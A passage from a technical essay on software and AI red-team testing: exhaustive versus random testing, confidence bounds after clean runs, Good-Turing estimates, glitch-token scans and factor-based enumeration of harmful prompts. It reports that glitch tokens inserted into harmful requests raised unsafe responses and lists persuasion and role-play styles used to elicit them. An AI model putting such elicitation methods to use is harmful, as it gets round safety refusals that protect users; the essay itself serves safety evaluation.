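| Labyrinth | 6% at 6, 7% at 7, 94% at 8 |
| Knight's tour | 0% at 5, 77% at 6, 78% at 7 |

The limits are all small, but raising the limit by one can increase the share of altered programs caught from almost none to most of those that are detectable. For the knight's tour, there are at least 10^22 inputs up to a limit of 5, and together they expose practically none of the altered programs, so a tester who stopped there would learn almost nothing from all the passed tests. (Oetsch and colleagues compared the programs with a solver, so they didn't have to run each input separately.) The jump probably occurs because a knight can't make a round trip of a square board with fewer than six squares to a side.

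Oetsch and colleagues suggest starting with a limit equal to the number of objects named in the program plus the largest number of variables in any one of its rules. Their benchmarks needed a slightly higher limit, by a few objects at most.

They also had a perfect oracle, since they could compare each altered program with the correct one. Work published in 2025 used more realistic oracles and still found that small inputs can expose a high share of the errors. That share depended on the benchmark, and the scores were reliable only with a suitable oracle.

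Even if most bugs have small triggers, random testing may find them just as well. Marinov and colleagues compared exhaustive and random testing on ten data structures, using equal numbers of tests. For search trees, the exhaustive set contained all 8,772 inputs up to a limit of 6, and the random set was drawn from the 41,300 inputs up to a limit of 7. The random sets caught fewer altered versions of the code on five structures, the same number on three and more on two.

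Enumeration came out ahead on five structures, but never by more than one percentage point. Random sampling won by about two points on one structure and five on Fibonacci heaps. In both cases the enumeration had stopped at a limit of 4, and raising the limit to 5 exposed further bugs. Sampling beyond the limit therefore gained more where the limit was too low than enumeration gained where it was high enough. This is a point in favour of combining the two methods, although Marinov and colleagues did not try it.

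### How many factors a failure needs

A trigger can also be small in that it involves only a few features of the input, however large the input is. The standard evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to its *Combinatorial testing*, one factor or two interacting factors trigger most software failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. Nobody has yet observed a failure that needs more than six.

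The data cover medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. NIST notes that all but one of the studies looked at naturally occurring failures. The exception, on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, used injected errors.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) conclude in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that testing every combination of n factors is as good as testing everything if no failure in the system involves more than n factors and the system's behaviour doesn't depend on complicated sequences of events.

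A system with ten factors, each with three possible values, has 3^10 = 59,049 configurations. A covering array of strength two, which includes every pair of values, needs at least 9 tests, and one of strength six needs at least 3^6 = 729. In practice both need somewhat more than the minimum, but even the larger array could be much smaller than the full set.

However, the same finding also favors random testing. A random configuration contains any particular pair of values one time in 9, so 50 random tests would miss a two-factor failure only 0.3 percent of the time. The array has a clearer advantage when a failure depends on many factors. A random configuration contains a particular combination of six values one time in 729, so a thousand random tests would miss it 25 percent of the time.

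The limit of six describes failures that people noticed and traced to a cause. A failure that needs eight factors would occur very rarely, and whoever saw it might never find the cause. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff provide some support for this concern in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*. They find that bugs that are hard to reproduce, which matter most to someone looking for rare failures, tend to involve more interacting factors than simple bugs.

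### What injected bugs can show

Most of these comparisons use injected bugs so that the researchers know which bugs there are to find. With real bugs, they can count the ones each method found but not the ones both missed.

Even when researchers inject the bugs, the number of detectable ones can be uncertain. Chin and Pearce (2021) made 1,826 altered versions of 31 programs in Whiley, a language in which programmers state what each function requires and guarantees. Their tests missed 326 of the altered versions. The researchers inspected 33 of these and found that only 9 contained a bug that a test could detect. If that sample is typical, the tests caught about 94 percent of the detectable bugs, rather than the 82 percent implied by the raw count. Keles and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their bugs by hand and making sure each one broke a property.

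It is less clear how well injected bugs represent real ones. Injecting a bug usually means changing a single symbol in a correct program. Programmers do make such mistakes, but they also forget whole cases or misunderstand what the program is supposed to do. A program may also switch methods for large inputs, like the sorting programs that do so at around 18 elements. Injecting bugs into programs without such a threshold doesn't measure how often real bugs lie beyond one.

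*Testing Container Classes* (Sharma, Gligoric and colleagues, 2011) compared random testing with a systematic method on 13 data structures, using sequences of operations that add and remove items. The systematic method tries short sequences first and doesn't extend those that lead to a structure whose shape has already come up. On injected bugs and a measure of code coverage taken together, the systematic method did better on five structures, random testing did better on four, and the other four had no clear winner. Random testing was about seven times as fast.

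Random testing also exposed three real bugs in two data structures used as benchmarks in earlier studies. The systematic methods in those studies had missed all three because they thoroughly tested short sequences of operations, and these bugs needed longer ones. The random tests were 200 operations long. Two of the bugs came from a copy-and-paste mistake and the third from an omission, which swapping one symbol for another would be unlikely to imitate.

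Three bugs are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that results on injected bugs may make short tests look more adequate than they are.

### When each method wins

Suppose a failing input is in position K on the enumerator's list and a random test triggers the failure with probability p. Random testing needs 1/p tests on average, so enumeration needs fewer when K is less than 1/p. The share of valid inputs and the size of the smallest trigger affect both K and p, and the resources each test uses determine whether either method can run enough tests to find the failure.

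When valid inputs are scarce, enumeration in order of size often wastes fewer tests than random generation that ignores validity, because small inputs are more likely to be valid. A hand-written random generator that produces only valid inputs can reverse that advantage, as the Haskell results show.

Enumerators can also skip many invalid candidates. Korat, the tool that Marinov and colleagues used, has 1,769,472 candidates to consider when it builds search trees with up to three nodes, but these include only 15 distinct valid trees. If its validity check rejects a candidate after reading a few parts of it, Korat skips every other candidate with the same values in those parts. This let it cover far larger spaces in under two minutes.

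Some programs have no small valid inputs. One of the programs that Chin and Pearce tested plays tic-tac-toe and requires a board of nine squares. Their largest limit allowed arrays of four elements, so the tests never included a valid board.

Random testing has the advantage when the input that triggers a failure is large, because the number of inputs to enumerate grows exponentially with size, while the chance of hitting the failure at random may hardly fall. The type of data structure also matters. Sharma and colleagues found that systematic testing tended to do better on trees, where tests had to build complicated shapes, and random testing on structures that required long sequences of operations.

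The time each test takes limits how far an enumerator can go. With a million tests, a tester can check every binary tree with up to 12 branches. If each test takes a thousand times as long, there is time for only a thousand tests, enough to check every tree with up to seven branches. The same reduction lowers random testing's chance of finding a failure that one random test in 10,000 triggers from near certainty to about 10 percent. If that failure needs nine branches, an enumerator that stops at seven can't find it at all.

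Testers can run fewer tests by sampling from a bounded set of inputs instead of enumerating all of it. Chin and Pearce tried this on 126 small Whiley programs with known errors, using several limits on the inputs and several sampling rates. Their medium limit allowed integers from −2 to 2 and arrays of up to two elements, and their largest allowed integers from −4 to 4 and arrays of up to four.

| Inputs tested | Total time | Programs identified as faulty |
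|---|---|---|
| All, medium limit | 8.5 s | 83% |
| One in ten, medium limit | 1.0 s | 83% |
| All, largest limit | 95.4 s | 84% |
| One in a thousand, largest limit | 14.7 s | 82% |

Testing only one input in every thousand lowered the detection rate by two percentage points. Sampling this sparsely works when a faulty program fails on many of the inputs in the region, as most of these evidently did. It would almost certainly miss a failure that only one input triggers.

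## What does a test run without failures prove, and how should a budget be split?

A tester looking for a rare failure will usually finish without finding one. What that result proves depends on how the tester chose the inputs. Random tests give an upper bound on how often failures occur. Testing every input in a set rules out failures within that set, but not outside it. Each test takes time and money, so the tester has to decide how to split the budget between the two methods.

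### What clean random tests prove

Suppose that each test draws a fresh prompt from the deployment distribution and samples one response to it. Let p be the chance that such a test fails, which is the model's overall failure rate. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that they reveal at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n, as it was for repeated responses to a single prompt. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often an unsafe model would pass every test:

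| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first column of results matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, and the second matches the size of the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed.

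To get a bound from a clean run, we can work backwards and ask which failure rates would have made it unlikely. The dividing line at 5 percent is the rate for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n random tests produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests the bound is 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000, and after 520 it is about 1 in 174. The 95 percent describes the method, in that a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty if the true rate were above 3/n. For 90 percent confidence the bound is 2.3/n, which *SignalCount* (2026) uses when a sample of database records contains no match. The bound still holds when tests are drawn without repeats, and is then more conservative.

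Kaur also uses a clean run to compare two possible failure rates. A model that fails once in 200 responses is about 14 times as likely to pass 520 tests as one that fails once in 100. Between rates of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000, the ratio is only 1.3. So the run gives strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Even a run with one failure can favour the lower rate. A model that fails once in 100 responses would average about five failures in 520 tests, so seeing only one favours the 1 in 200 rate by about 7 to 1.

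The bound assumes that the tests are independent, but benchmark prompts often come in families built from one template. If each family has 25 prompts and their results have a modest correlation of 0.1, Kaur's formula treats 520 prompts as equivalent to about 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 2 percent instead of 0.6 percent, though Kaur calls this correction a first approximation. When a red-teamer builds each prompt on the model's last reply, a sequence of a hundred prompts counts as one trial.

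The prompts must also come from the distribution the bound is meant to cover. A run without failures on benchmark prompts doesn't bound the failure rate in ordinary use, because the failures may all come from prompts that the benchmark rarely includes. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The benchmark prompts may still be a good sample of attacks, but nobody has published a large enough collection of real attacks to check.

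Finally, the judge may miss failures. If it catches only a fraction TPR (the true positive rate) of them, the tests detect failures at a rate of TPR × p, and the upper bound on p rises from 3/n to 3/(TPR × n). For a judge that catches 60 percent of failures, the bound is 5/n.

### Adding a complete list

Unlike random sampling, enumeration can prove that a region contains no failures, without needing a confidence level. This requires every prompt on the list to pass. It also assumes, for now, that the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, that the oracle makes no mistakes and that the list includes every prompt in the region. The result doesn't apply to prompts outside the region.

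Now suppose that a tester can afford N tests. E of them go through a list of prompts that together make up a share m of the deployment distribution. The other N − E tests sample the remaining traffic at random. If everything passes, the failure rate is zero on the list and, by the rule of three, at most 3/(N − E) elsewhere. The rest of the traffic has a share of 1 − m, so the bound on the overall failure rate is

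(1 − m) × 3/(N − E)

Spending all N tests on random samples would have given 3/N. The combined bound is lower when N × (1 − m) < N − E, which simplifies to

m > E/N

With 10,000 tests, half of them spent on the list, the list has to cover more than half of the traffic:

| Share of traffic on the list | Bound from combined testing | Bound from random testing alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
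| 20% | 0.00048 | 0.0003 |
| 50% | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 80% | 0.00012 | 0.0003 |

In other words, the average prompt on the list has to account for more than one message in N. For ordinary users, it therefore helps to list the prompts they send most. The invented assistant accepts only 1,000 prompts, and ten of them make up 90 percent of its traffic. A hundred random tests give a bound of 3 percent. Testing the ten common prompts once each and spending the other 90 tests on the rest of the traffic lowers the bound to 0.33 percent.

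A developer with access to traffic can measure m. They can easily sample the remainder by drawing messages as usual and discarding any on the list before sending the rest to the model.

Listing prompts that people hardly ever send raises the average-case bound by at most a factor of N/(N − E), which it reaches when m is zero. In that case, using a tenth of the budget on the list raises the bound by 11 percent, using half doubles it, and using nine tenths makes it ten times as high.

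In return, the tester gets a worst-case guarantee for the listed prompts, which random testing can't supply. An adversary may pick a prompt that hardly anyone else sends, but if it is on the list, the tester has already checked it. A tester worried about adversaries might well accept an 11 percent looser bound on the average to get this guarantee, if an adversary would look in the listed region.

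### When responses vary

All of this assumed that one response is enough to tell whether a prompt is safe. With a language model, one clean response is only one trial, and the upper bound on the prompt's failure rate for n = 1 is 1 − 0.05 = 95 percent. A prompt that produces unsafe responses 19 times out of 20 would still pass a single test 5 percent of the time.

Testing each prompt on a list once can bound the average elicitation probability across the list. If 5,000 prompts each give one clean response, that average, counting each prompt equally, is at most about 3/5,000. But any one of the prompts could still have a high elicitation probability.

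The combined bound also loses its advantage. Suppose a model gives an unsafe response to every prompt with the same small probability p. Then N responses are all safe with probability (1 − p)^N, whichever prompts the tester picks, so no choice of prompts can bring the guaranteed bound below about 3/N. Testing a list of popular prompts lowered the bound earlier only under the assumption that one test shows whether a prompt can ever produce an unsafe response.

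To say anything useful about each prompt, the tester has to repeat it, which leaves room for fewer prompts. Here are four ways to spend 5,000 responses on a list:

| Prompts on the list | Responses to each | 95% bound on each elicitation probability if all are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 95% |
| 500 | 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 100 | 3% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The bound holds even for the worst prompt on the list. If any prompt failed more often than the bound allows, there would be at least a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure among its own responses. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of bound to single prompts, then look for guarantees that repeated sampling can't give.

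Once some prompts fail, though, the tester can't simply claim the bound for those that passed. If 5,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 percent and each get 299 responses, about 250 will pass by chance. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities*, a 2026 paper on sequential sampling design, deals with a related problem in reliability engineering, where people watch many components at once and most never fail during the test.

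A single response can mislead even about a model's usual behaviour. In Larsen's repeated tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, one response agreed with the verdict from many samples 92.5 percent of the time when the temperature varied, 98.7 percent at temperature zero and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. Larsen recommends ten responses per prompt when pooling temperatures, which brings agreement above 97 percent. That may be enough to learn whether a model normally refuses a request, but ten responses without a failure are still consistent with an elicitation probability of 26 percent.

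Reports of test results often don't clearly distinguish between prompts and responses. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which describes a test of five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts. Four prompts counted as failures. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so a reader can estimate the share of prompts that failed but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is what users would experience.

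Repeating prompts is mostly a waste when estimating the average failure rate, because two responses to one prompt provide less information than responses to two independently drawn prompts. A tester who wants both kinds of result needs a separate budget for each. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the repetition needed by extrapolating from a hundred responses per prompt to a thousand, but the extrapolation relies on assumptions about the prompts that have not yet failed.

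### Which method should go first?

The formulas so far assume that every test takes the same amount of time. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) ask how much longer a systematic test can take than a random one before random testing becomes more efficient.

Böhme and Paul divide a program's inputs into groups called partitions. Either every input in a partition triggers the same error or none triggers any error, so one test settles the whole partition. A random test takes one unit of time and picks any input with equal probability, so it may land in a partition that an earlier test has settled. A systematic test always lands in a new partition, chosen at random from those left, but it takes c units because finding that partition requires extra analysis. They define confidence as the share of all inputs that lie in settled partitions,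 which is unrelated to the 95 percent in the rule of three.

If there are k partitions of equal size, then after n units of time the two methods have settled, on average,

systematic: n/(c × k)

random: 1 − (1 − 1/k)^n

With 100 partitions and systematic tests that take twice as long as random ones, random testing has covered 55 percent of the partitions after 80 units of time, while systematic testing has covered 40 percent. Both reach about 80 percent after 160 units. Systematic testing then leads, because a growing share of random tests fall in partitions that have already been tested.

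To reach a confidence of x, systematic testing needs x × c × k units of time and random testing needs about −k × ln(1 − x). They break even when

c = −ln(1 − x) / x

At 90 percent confidence this is about 2.6. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test has to take less than 26.

For partitions of unequal size, Böhme and Paul derive a limit that depends only on x:

c < 1 / (e × x × (1 − x))

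At 90 percent confidence this limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test can take at most 41. If it takes longer, systematic testing will, on average, reach 90 percent confidence later than random testing, whatever the program. Systematic testing may still be slower when each test takes less than 41 milliseconds, since the break-even point for equal partitions is 26. The limit is even looser at 99 percent confidence, where it is 37 times the duration of a random test, although the true break-even point never exceeded 7 times in simulations with four different patterns of partition sizes.

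Systematic testing compares better with random testing when the goal is to find as many errors as possible and the errors lie in tiny partitions. In one simulation by Böhme and Paul, 20 of 1,000 partitions contained errors, and most partitions held less than a millionth of the inputs. Random testing found fewer than three of the errors in 10,000 tests. A systematic method could have taken up to 100 times as long per test and still found as many errors in the same time. Of the cases they simulated, this one most resembles a search for rare unsafe behaviour.

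Their hybrid method starts at random and switches to systematic testing when the expected wait for a new partition exceeds c. Suppose that random testing has settled j of k equal partitions. The next test finds a new one with probability 1 − j/k, so the average wait is 1/(1 − j/k) tests, and the time to switch is when

j = k × (1 − 1/c)

If a systematic test uses five times as much of the budget as a random one, the hybrid switches methods after discovering 80 percent of the partitions. In practice, the tester doesn't know k, so the method estimates the wait for the next discovery from how quickly discoveries have been slowing down. In the simulations, the hybrid generally matched or beat the better of the two methods. It fell slightly behind for a while only when the partition sizes were most uneven.

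The Haskell tools that check all small inputs before sampling larger ones use the opposite order because they rest on different assumptions. Böhme and Paul's model doesn't account for input size, and their systematic tests run in random order, so starting with small inputs has no advantage. Someone who believes the small-scope hypothesis expects failures early in the list and also wants the first failing example to be short.

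Listing small inputs also takes little compute, but neighbours on a list often behave alike, and a list of reworded prompts could easily have this problem. If every input landed in a new partition, c would be about 1, and the hybrid would stop random testing almost at once. An enumerator that goes through 50 inputs for each new partition has an effective c of 50, which justifies a much longer random phase.

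The model doesn't transfer directly to language models. It assumes that errors are deterministic, and nobody has divided up the possible prompts in a way that would let a tester choose a new partition every time. The switching rule is still useful. The tester samples at random while that keeps revealing new failure modes, and changes method when it stops. To apply the rule, the tester has to estimate how likely the next random test is to reveal a new failure mode.

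### Estimating what remains unseen

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this while breaking the Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025).

The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

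f₁/n

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Here is an invented example. A tester samples 10,000 prompts at random, with one response to each, and gets 60 failures, which fall into nine failure modes:

| Failure modes | Failures in each |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 31, 14, 6 |
| D, E | 3, 2 |
| F, G, H, I | 1 each |

Four modes appeared only once in 10,000 tests, so the chance that the next test reveals a new one is about 4/10,000, or 1 in 2,500. By Böhme and Paul's rule, the tester should switch to a structured search if that search can find a new mode using less of the budget than 2,500 random tests would.

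To see why we count single appearances, imagine n + 1 tests in random order. The last test reveals something new exactly when it is the only one of its kind. Each test is equally likely to come last, so the probability of this is the expected number of single appearances among them divided by n + 1. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) shows that using n tests instead adds an upward bias of less than 1/n.

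Böhme, who treats software testing as the discovery of species, also uses a formula from ecology to estimate how many failure modes remain unseen. The estimate is roughly f₁²/(2 × f₂), where f₂ is the number of modes seen exactly twice. In the example, only mode E appeared twice, so the estimate is 16/2 = 8 further modes. By that estimate, the tester has found about half of the failure modes, even though fewer than one test in 2,000 would reveal another.

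Böhme tried these methods on a fuzzer, a program that feeds software many randomly altered inputs, while it tested an image-processing library. Each distinct path through the code counted as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 1 in 142,000. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 1 in 1.3 million. No input had crashed the library. Since a crash would have counted as something new, the estimate is also an approximate upper limit on the chance of a crash.

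The rule of three would give a much tighter bound on the crash rate alone. If the inputs had been independent random samples, 63.6 million without a crash would limit the rate to about 1 in 21 million. The Good-Turing figure is higher because it includes every new path, harmless or not. It is useful for judging whether more testing of the same kind would uncover unfamiliar behaviour.

A tester who counts only failure modes can't use the Good-Turing estimate after a run without failures. No failure mode has appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of seeing a new one is zero, which is far too strong a conclusion to draw from the run. The tester can instead use the rule of three or sort all the responses, including the safe ones, into kinds of behaviour.

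Small counts also make the estimate rough. The number of single appearances was four, but it could easily have been two or six. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general guarantee from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz. For 10,000 samples, it limits the error to about five percentage points with 95 percent confidence, which is over 100 times the estimate in the example. The usual error is smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution, but 1 in 2,500 is still not a firm bound.

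### Random samples and fixed categories

The Good-Turing estimate needs random samples because it infers how rare failure modes are from how often they repeat. An enumerator tests each prompt once, so the count for a failure mode depends on how many of its prompts are on the list, not on how often users would encounter it. A search that returns to whatever worked before repeats known failures and leaves few that appear only once, which makes the testing look nearly complete.

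Fuzzers have this bias too, since they build on inputs that reached new code. Böhme found that the estimates still worked fairly well over long runs on six programs, as discoveries slowed and the bias shrank. Early in a run, they could be badly wrong. Ten minutes into the test of the image library, a related formula predicted that the share of code covered would rise from 70.5 to 71.7 percent in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3 percent.

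In a combined test, therefore, the estimate should use only the results from the random part. The estimate remains valid when the model samples its responses, provided each test draws a new prompt and one response to it, because each prompt-response pair is then one independent observation. Böhme similarly suggests treating a program's random choices as part of its input.

The way of sorting failures into modes also has to stay fixed, since it determines what counts as new and can change the estimate even when the model's behaviour is the same. If a stricter judge decided that the three failures in mode D had three different causes, the example would have seven single appearances instead of four, and the estimate would rise from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 1,400. If the judge put all 60 failures in one mode, the estimate would be zero.

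Others who apply the method to machine learning have found that the estimate depends on how outcomes are grouped. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups model outputs by the words they share, which leaves paraphrases in separate groups, so it treats the resulting estimates as upper bounds. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) first counted 14 activities in data from wearable sensors, then split them into 78 states by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. After the split, the same recordings appeared to cover much less of what the device would encounter in use. A tester who writes new categories while reading the failures can push the estimate up or down without noticing.

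Some methods start from a list of targets, so they don't need to estimate how many remain unseen. In *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) calculate in advance how many random tests to run before further ones are unlikely to reach new code. Their method relies on being able to count a program's statements, and there is no comparable list of a language model's failure modes.

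Even a good estimate applies only to the generator that produced the samples. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets the remaining risk as the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources, and a similar or less efficient tool, finds a vulnerability the tester missed. An attacker who writes prompts differently draws from a different distribution, and the tester has no counts from it.

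## Which parts of the space of prompts can be enumerated?

To guarantee that a region contains no failures, a tester needs a list of everything in it. A program can write such a list for search trees, and in principle it could do the same for prompts, which are finite strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary. In practice the list quickly becomes too long as prompts get longer, so testers list something smaller, such as single tokens, attributes of prompts or the sentences of a small grammar. How much a tester can conclude from a complete list of this kind depends on how many prompts each item stands for.

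### Counting strings of tokens

Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Newer models have larger vocabularies, such as the 262,144 tokens of Google's Gemma 4 31B. A vocabulary of V tokens allows V^k prompts of k tokens. Here is how long it would take to send each of them once, at 1,000 prompts a second:

| Tokens in the prompt | Prompts, Llama 2 | Time | Prompts, Gemma 4 31B | Time |
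|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 32 seconds | 262,144 | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 1.0 × 10^9 | 12 days | 6.9 × 10^10 | 2 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 1,000 years | 1.8 × 10^16 | 570,000 years |

A ten-token prompt is only a short sentence, and even the smaller vocabulary allows about 10^45 of them.

A tester could finish enumerating only the shortest prompts, which are the least useful to test. A typical two-token prompt is a fragment of one word followed by a fragment of another, perhaps from a different language or from computer code. A request that a model should refuse usually has to name an action and a target, which takes more than two tokens. A tester who enumerates prompts by length will therefore run out of time before reaching most of the requests that matter.

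A prompt's length in tokens also doesn't measure how simple it is. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, builds its vocabulary by merging fragments that often occur together, so a long common word can be one token while a short rare one takes several. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, "Infrastructure" is a single token. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) deleted one of the tokenizer's merging rules, and the word became three tokens. A list of prompts ordered by length would start with spellings that were common in the tokenizer's training text, which wouldn't help much in finding simple requests.

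### Testing every token

The first row of the table is small enough to enumerate, and researchers have tested every token in a vocabulary to find glitch tokens, which a model handles abnormally. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains that glitch tokens arise because developers often train the tokenizer and the model on different text. A string may be common enough in the tokenizer's text to become a token but too rare in the model's text for the model to learn to use it. In an example from *GlitchPatch*, a model asked about "fort awesome" correctly describes a library of icons. Without the space, "fortawesome" is a single glitch token, and the model describes a game about building forts.

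The usual test is to have the model repeat the token. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, put each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens into the same short request, set the temperature to zero and checked whether the model returned the token exactly. It failed on 6,425 of them, about one in five. Checking the output is almost as simple as checking a sorting function's, because the tester knows the right answer in advance.

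The number of glitch tokens found depends heavily on how the tester asks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, tested the same Llama 2 model with prompts that contained worked examples and supplied the opening words of the answer. They asked it to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and classed a token as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. Even with the extra tasks, their figures imply only about 2,300 glitch tokens. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, consider a single repetition prompt too fragile and count a token only if the model fails with three different wordings. A scan of the whole vocabulary is therefore exhaustive only for the wording used, and another wording may give a different list.

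Zhang and colleagues' full scan of Llama 2 took over ten hours, or slightly more than a second per token. At that speed, testing every pair of tokens would take about 38 years. Two guided searches were much faster than the full scan but missed many glitch tokens:

| Method | Time | Glitch tokens found |
|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 10 h 20 min | 6,425 |
| GlitchHunter | 1 h 14 min | 1,955 (30%) |
| GlitchProber | 1 h 2 min | 4,446 (69%) |

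Li and colleagues' GlitchHunter uses the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent tokens inside the model. Glitch tokens tend to have similar vectors, so the search groups tokens by similarity, tests a few from each group and continues with the groups that look suspicious. Li and colleagues had measured a success rate of 65 percent on the same model, but against their own, shorter list of glitch tokens.

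GlitchProber tests a random tenth of the vocabulary and records the model's internal activity during the tests. It trains a classifier on the results and uses it to predict which of the remaining tokens are glitches. It then tests every token the classifier flags, which removes false positives, but it misses any glitch token the classifier labels as normal.

Wu and colleagues' search looks for tokens that leave the model uncertain about what to write next. It examines the neighbours of one token, tests those with the highest estimated uncertainty and moves to the one that leaves the model most uncertain. On Llama 2, its first 2,000 candidates included 532 glitch tokens, while a search for tokens with unusually small vectors found only 186 among its first 2,000. Many glitch tokens evidently don't have unusually small vectors. The full scan is valuable partly because it gives the total number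 of glitch tokens, without which a tester who used only the second search would not know how many it had missed.

Some testers instead use a fixed list of known glitch tokens. For example, the red-teaming tool garak includes a test that asks a model to repeat strings from such a list. These lists may not transfer well between models. Li and colleagues found that the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 share only about a third of their glitch tokens, even though they use the same tokenizer.

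Newer models still have many glitch tokens. In 2026, Tang and colleagues scanned the vocabularies of ten models, asking each model to repeat every token, spell it and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch if the model failed any of these tasks, and found 29,451 glitch tokens among the 248,320 in Qwen3.8-27B (12 percent) and 36,045 among the 262,144 in Gemma 4 31B (14 percent). This definition is broad, since 15 to 29 percent of the glitch tokens, depending on the model, failed only the counting task.

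A model that can't repeat a string isn't necessarily dangerous, but Tang and colleagues also tested safety directly. They inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and 23.4 percent of the responses were unsafe. Their repair, which replaces a glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, lowered the share to 6.1 percent. Since the text stayed the same, the difference must come from how the tokenizer had divided it. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), an earlier paper by much of the same team, reports a fall from 96 to 3 percent with a different repair, so the size of the effect varies greatly with the test.

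Testing every token individually doesn't rule out failures in pairs of tokens. To choose replacements for a glitch token, Tang and colleagues used only tokens that had passed all three tasks, and they also estimated how often adjacent pairs of these tokens failed. Without these estimates, the share of glitch tokens they could repair in Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.5 to 81.7 percent.

### Enumerating attributes instead of strings

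For longer prompts, the main substitute is to enumerate a factor model, which describes each prompt by a few attributes with a short list of values for each. Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRAL*, describe a tool that tests refusals this way, using three factors:

| Factor | Number of values | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Safety category | 14 | Animal abuse, financial crime, privacy violation and 11 others |
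| Writing style | 6 | Slang, uncommon dialect, technical terms, role-play, misspellings, question |
| Persuasion technique | 5 | Evidence, expert endorsement, misrepresentation, authority endorsement, logical appeal |

These values make 14 × 6 × 5 = 420 combinations, or cells. For each cell, ASTRAL uses GPT-3.5 to write prompts with those three attributes, sends them to the model under test, and uses GPT-3.5 again to judge the responses. Three prompts per cell come to 1,260 prompts, which is few enough to test every cell. Each cell describes a kind of request that somebody might actually send.

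ASTRAL can also use a covering array to avoid testing every cell, although Ugarte and colleagues ran the full product in their evaluation. An array that includes every pair of values from different factors needs at least 84 cells, because there are 14 × 6 = 84 ways to combine a category with a style. A simple rule achieves this minimum. Number the values of each factor from zero, and give each combination of category and style the technique whose number is

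(category + style) mod 5

which is the remainder after division by 5. Category 3 with style 4, for example, gets technique 2. Going through the six styles of any category uses all five techniques, and so does going through the 14 categories of any style. The 84 cells therefore contain all 184 pairs. With three prompts per cell, the run shrinks from 1,260 prompts to 252.

Covering every pair of values instead of the full product saves more as the number of factors grows. Ugarte and colleagues suggest adding language as a factor, since a model may be safe in one language and unsafe in another. With ten languages, the full product would grow to 4,200 cells, but 140 cells would be enough to cover every pair.

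A random draw of 84 cells would miss any given combination of category and style about a third of the time. If a failure also requires a particular technique, the array does no better than a random draw, because each has a 20 percent chance of including the right cell.

In Ugarte and colleagues' evaluation, the full set of 1,260 prompts drew more than twice as many unsafe responses from five of the seven models as 1,260 prompts from an existing dataset did. From the other two, the best version of ASTRAL drew 22 and 31 percent more. These results don't show how much the factors contributed, because the generator also had access to 20 prompts per category that had already made GPT-3.5 respond unsafely.

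### Grammars and templates

A grammar is a set of rules for building sentences, and a program can list everything the rules allow up to a chosen size. Here is a small, harmless one:

| Part | Choices |
|---|---|
| Question | An opening followed by a picture |
| Opening | "What is shown in", "What can I see in" or "Can you tell me what is in" |
| Picture | A medium followed by either a subject or another picture |
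| Medium | "a photo of" or "a drawing of" |
| Subject | "a cat" or "a boat" |

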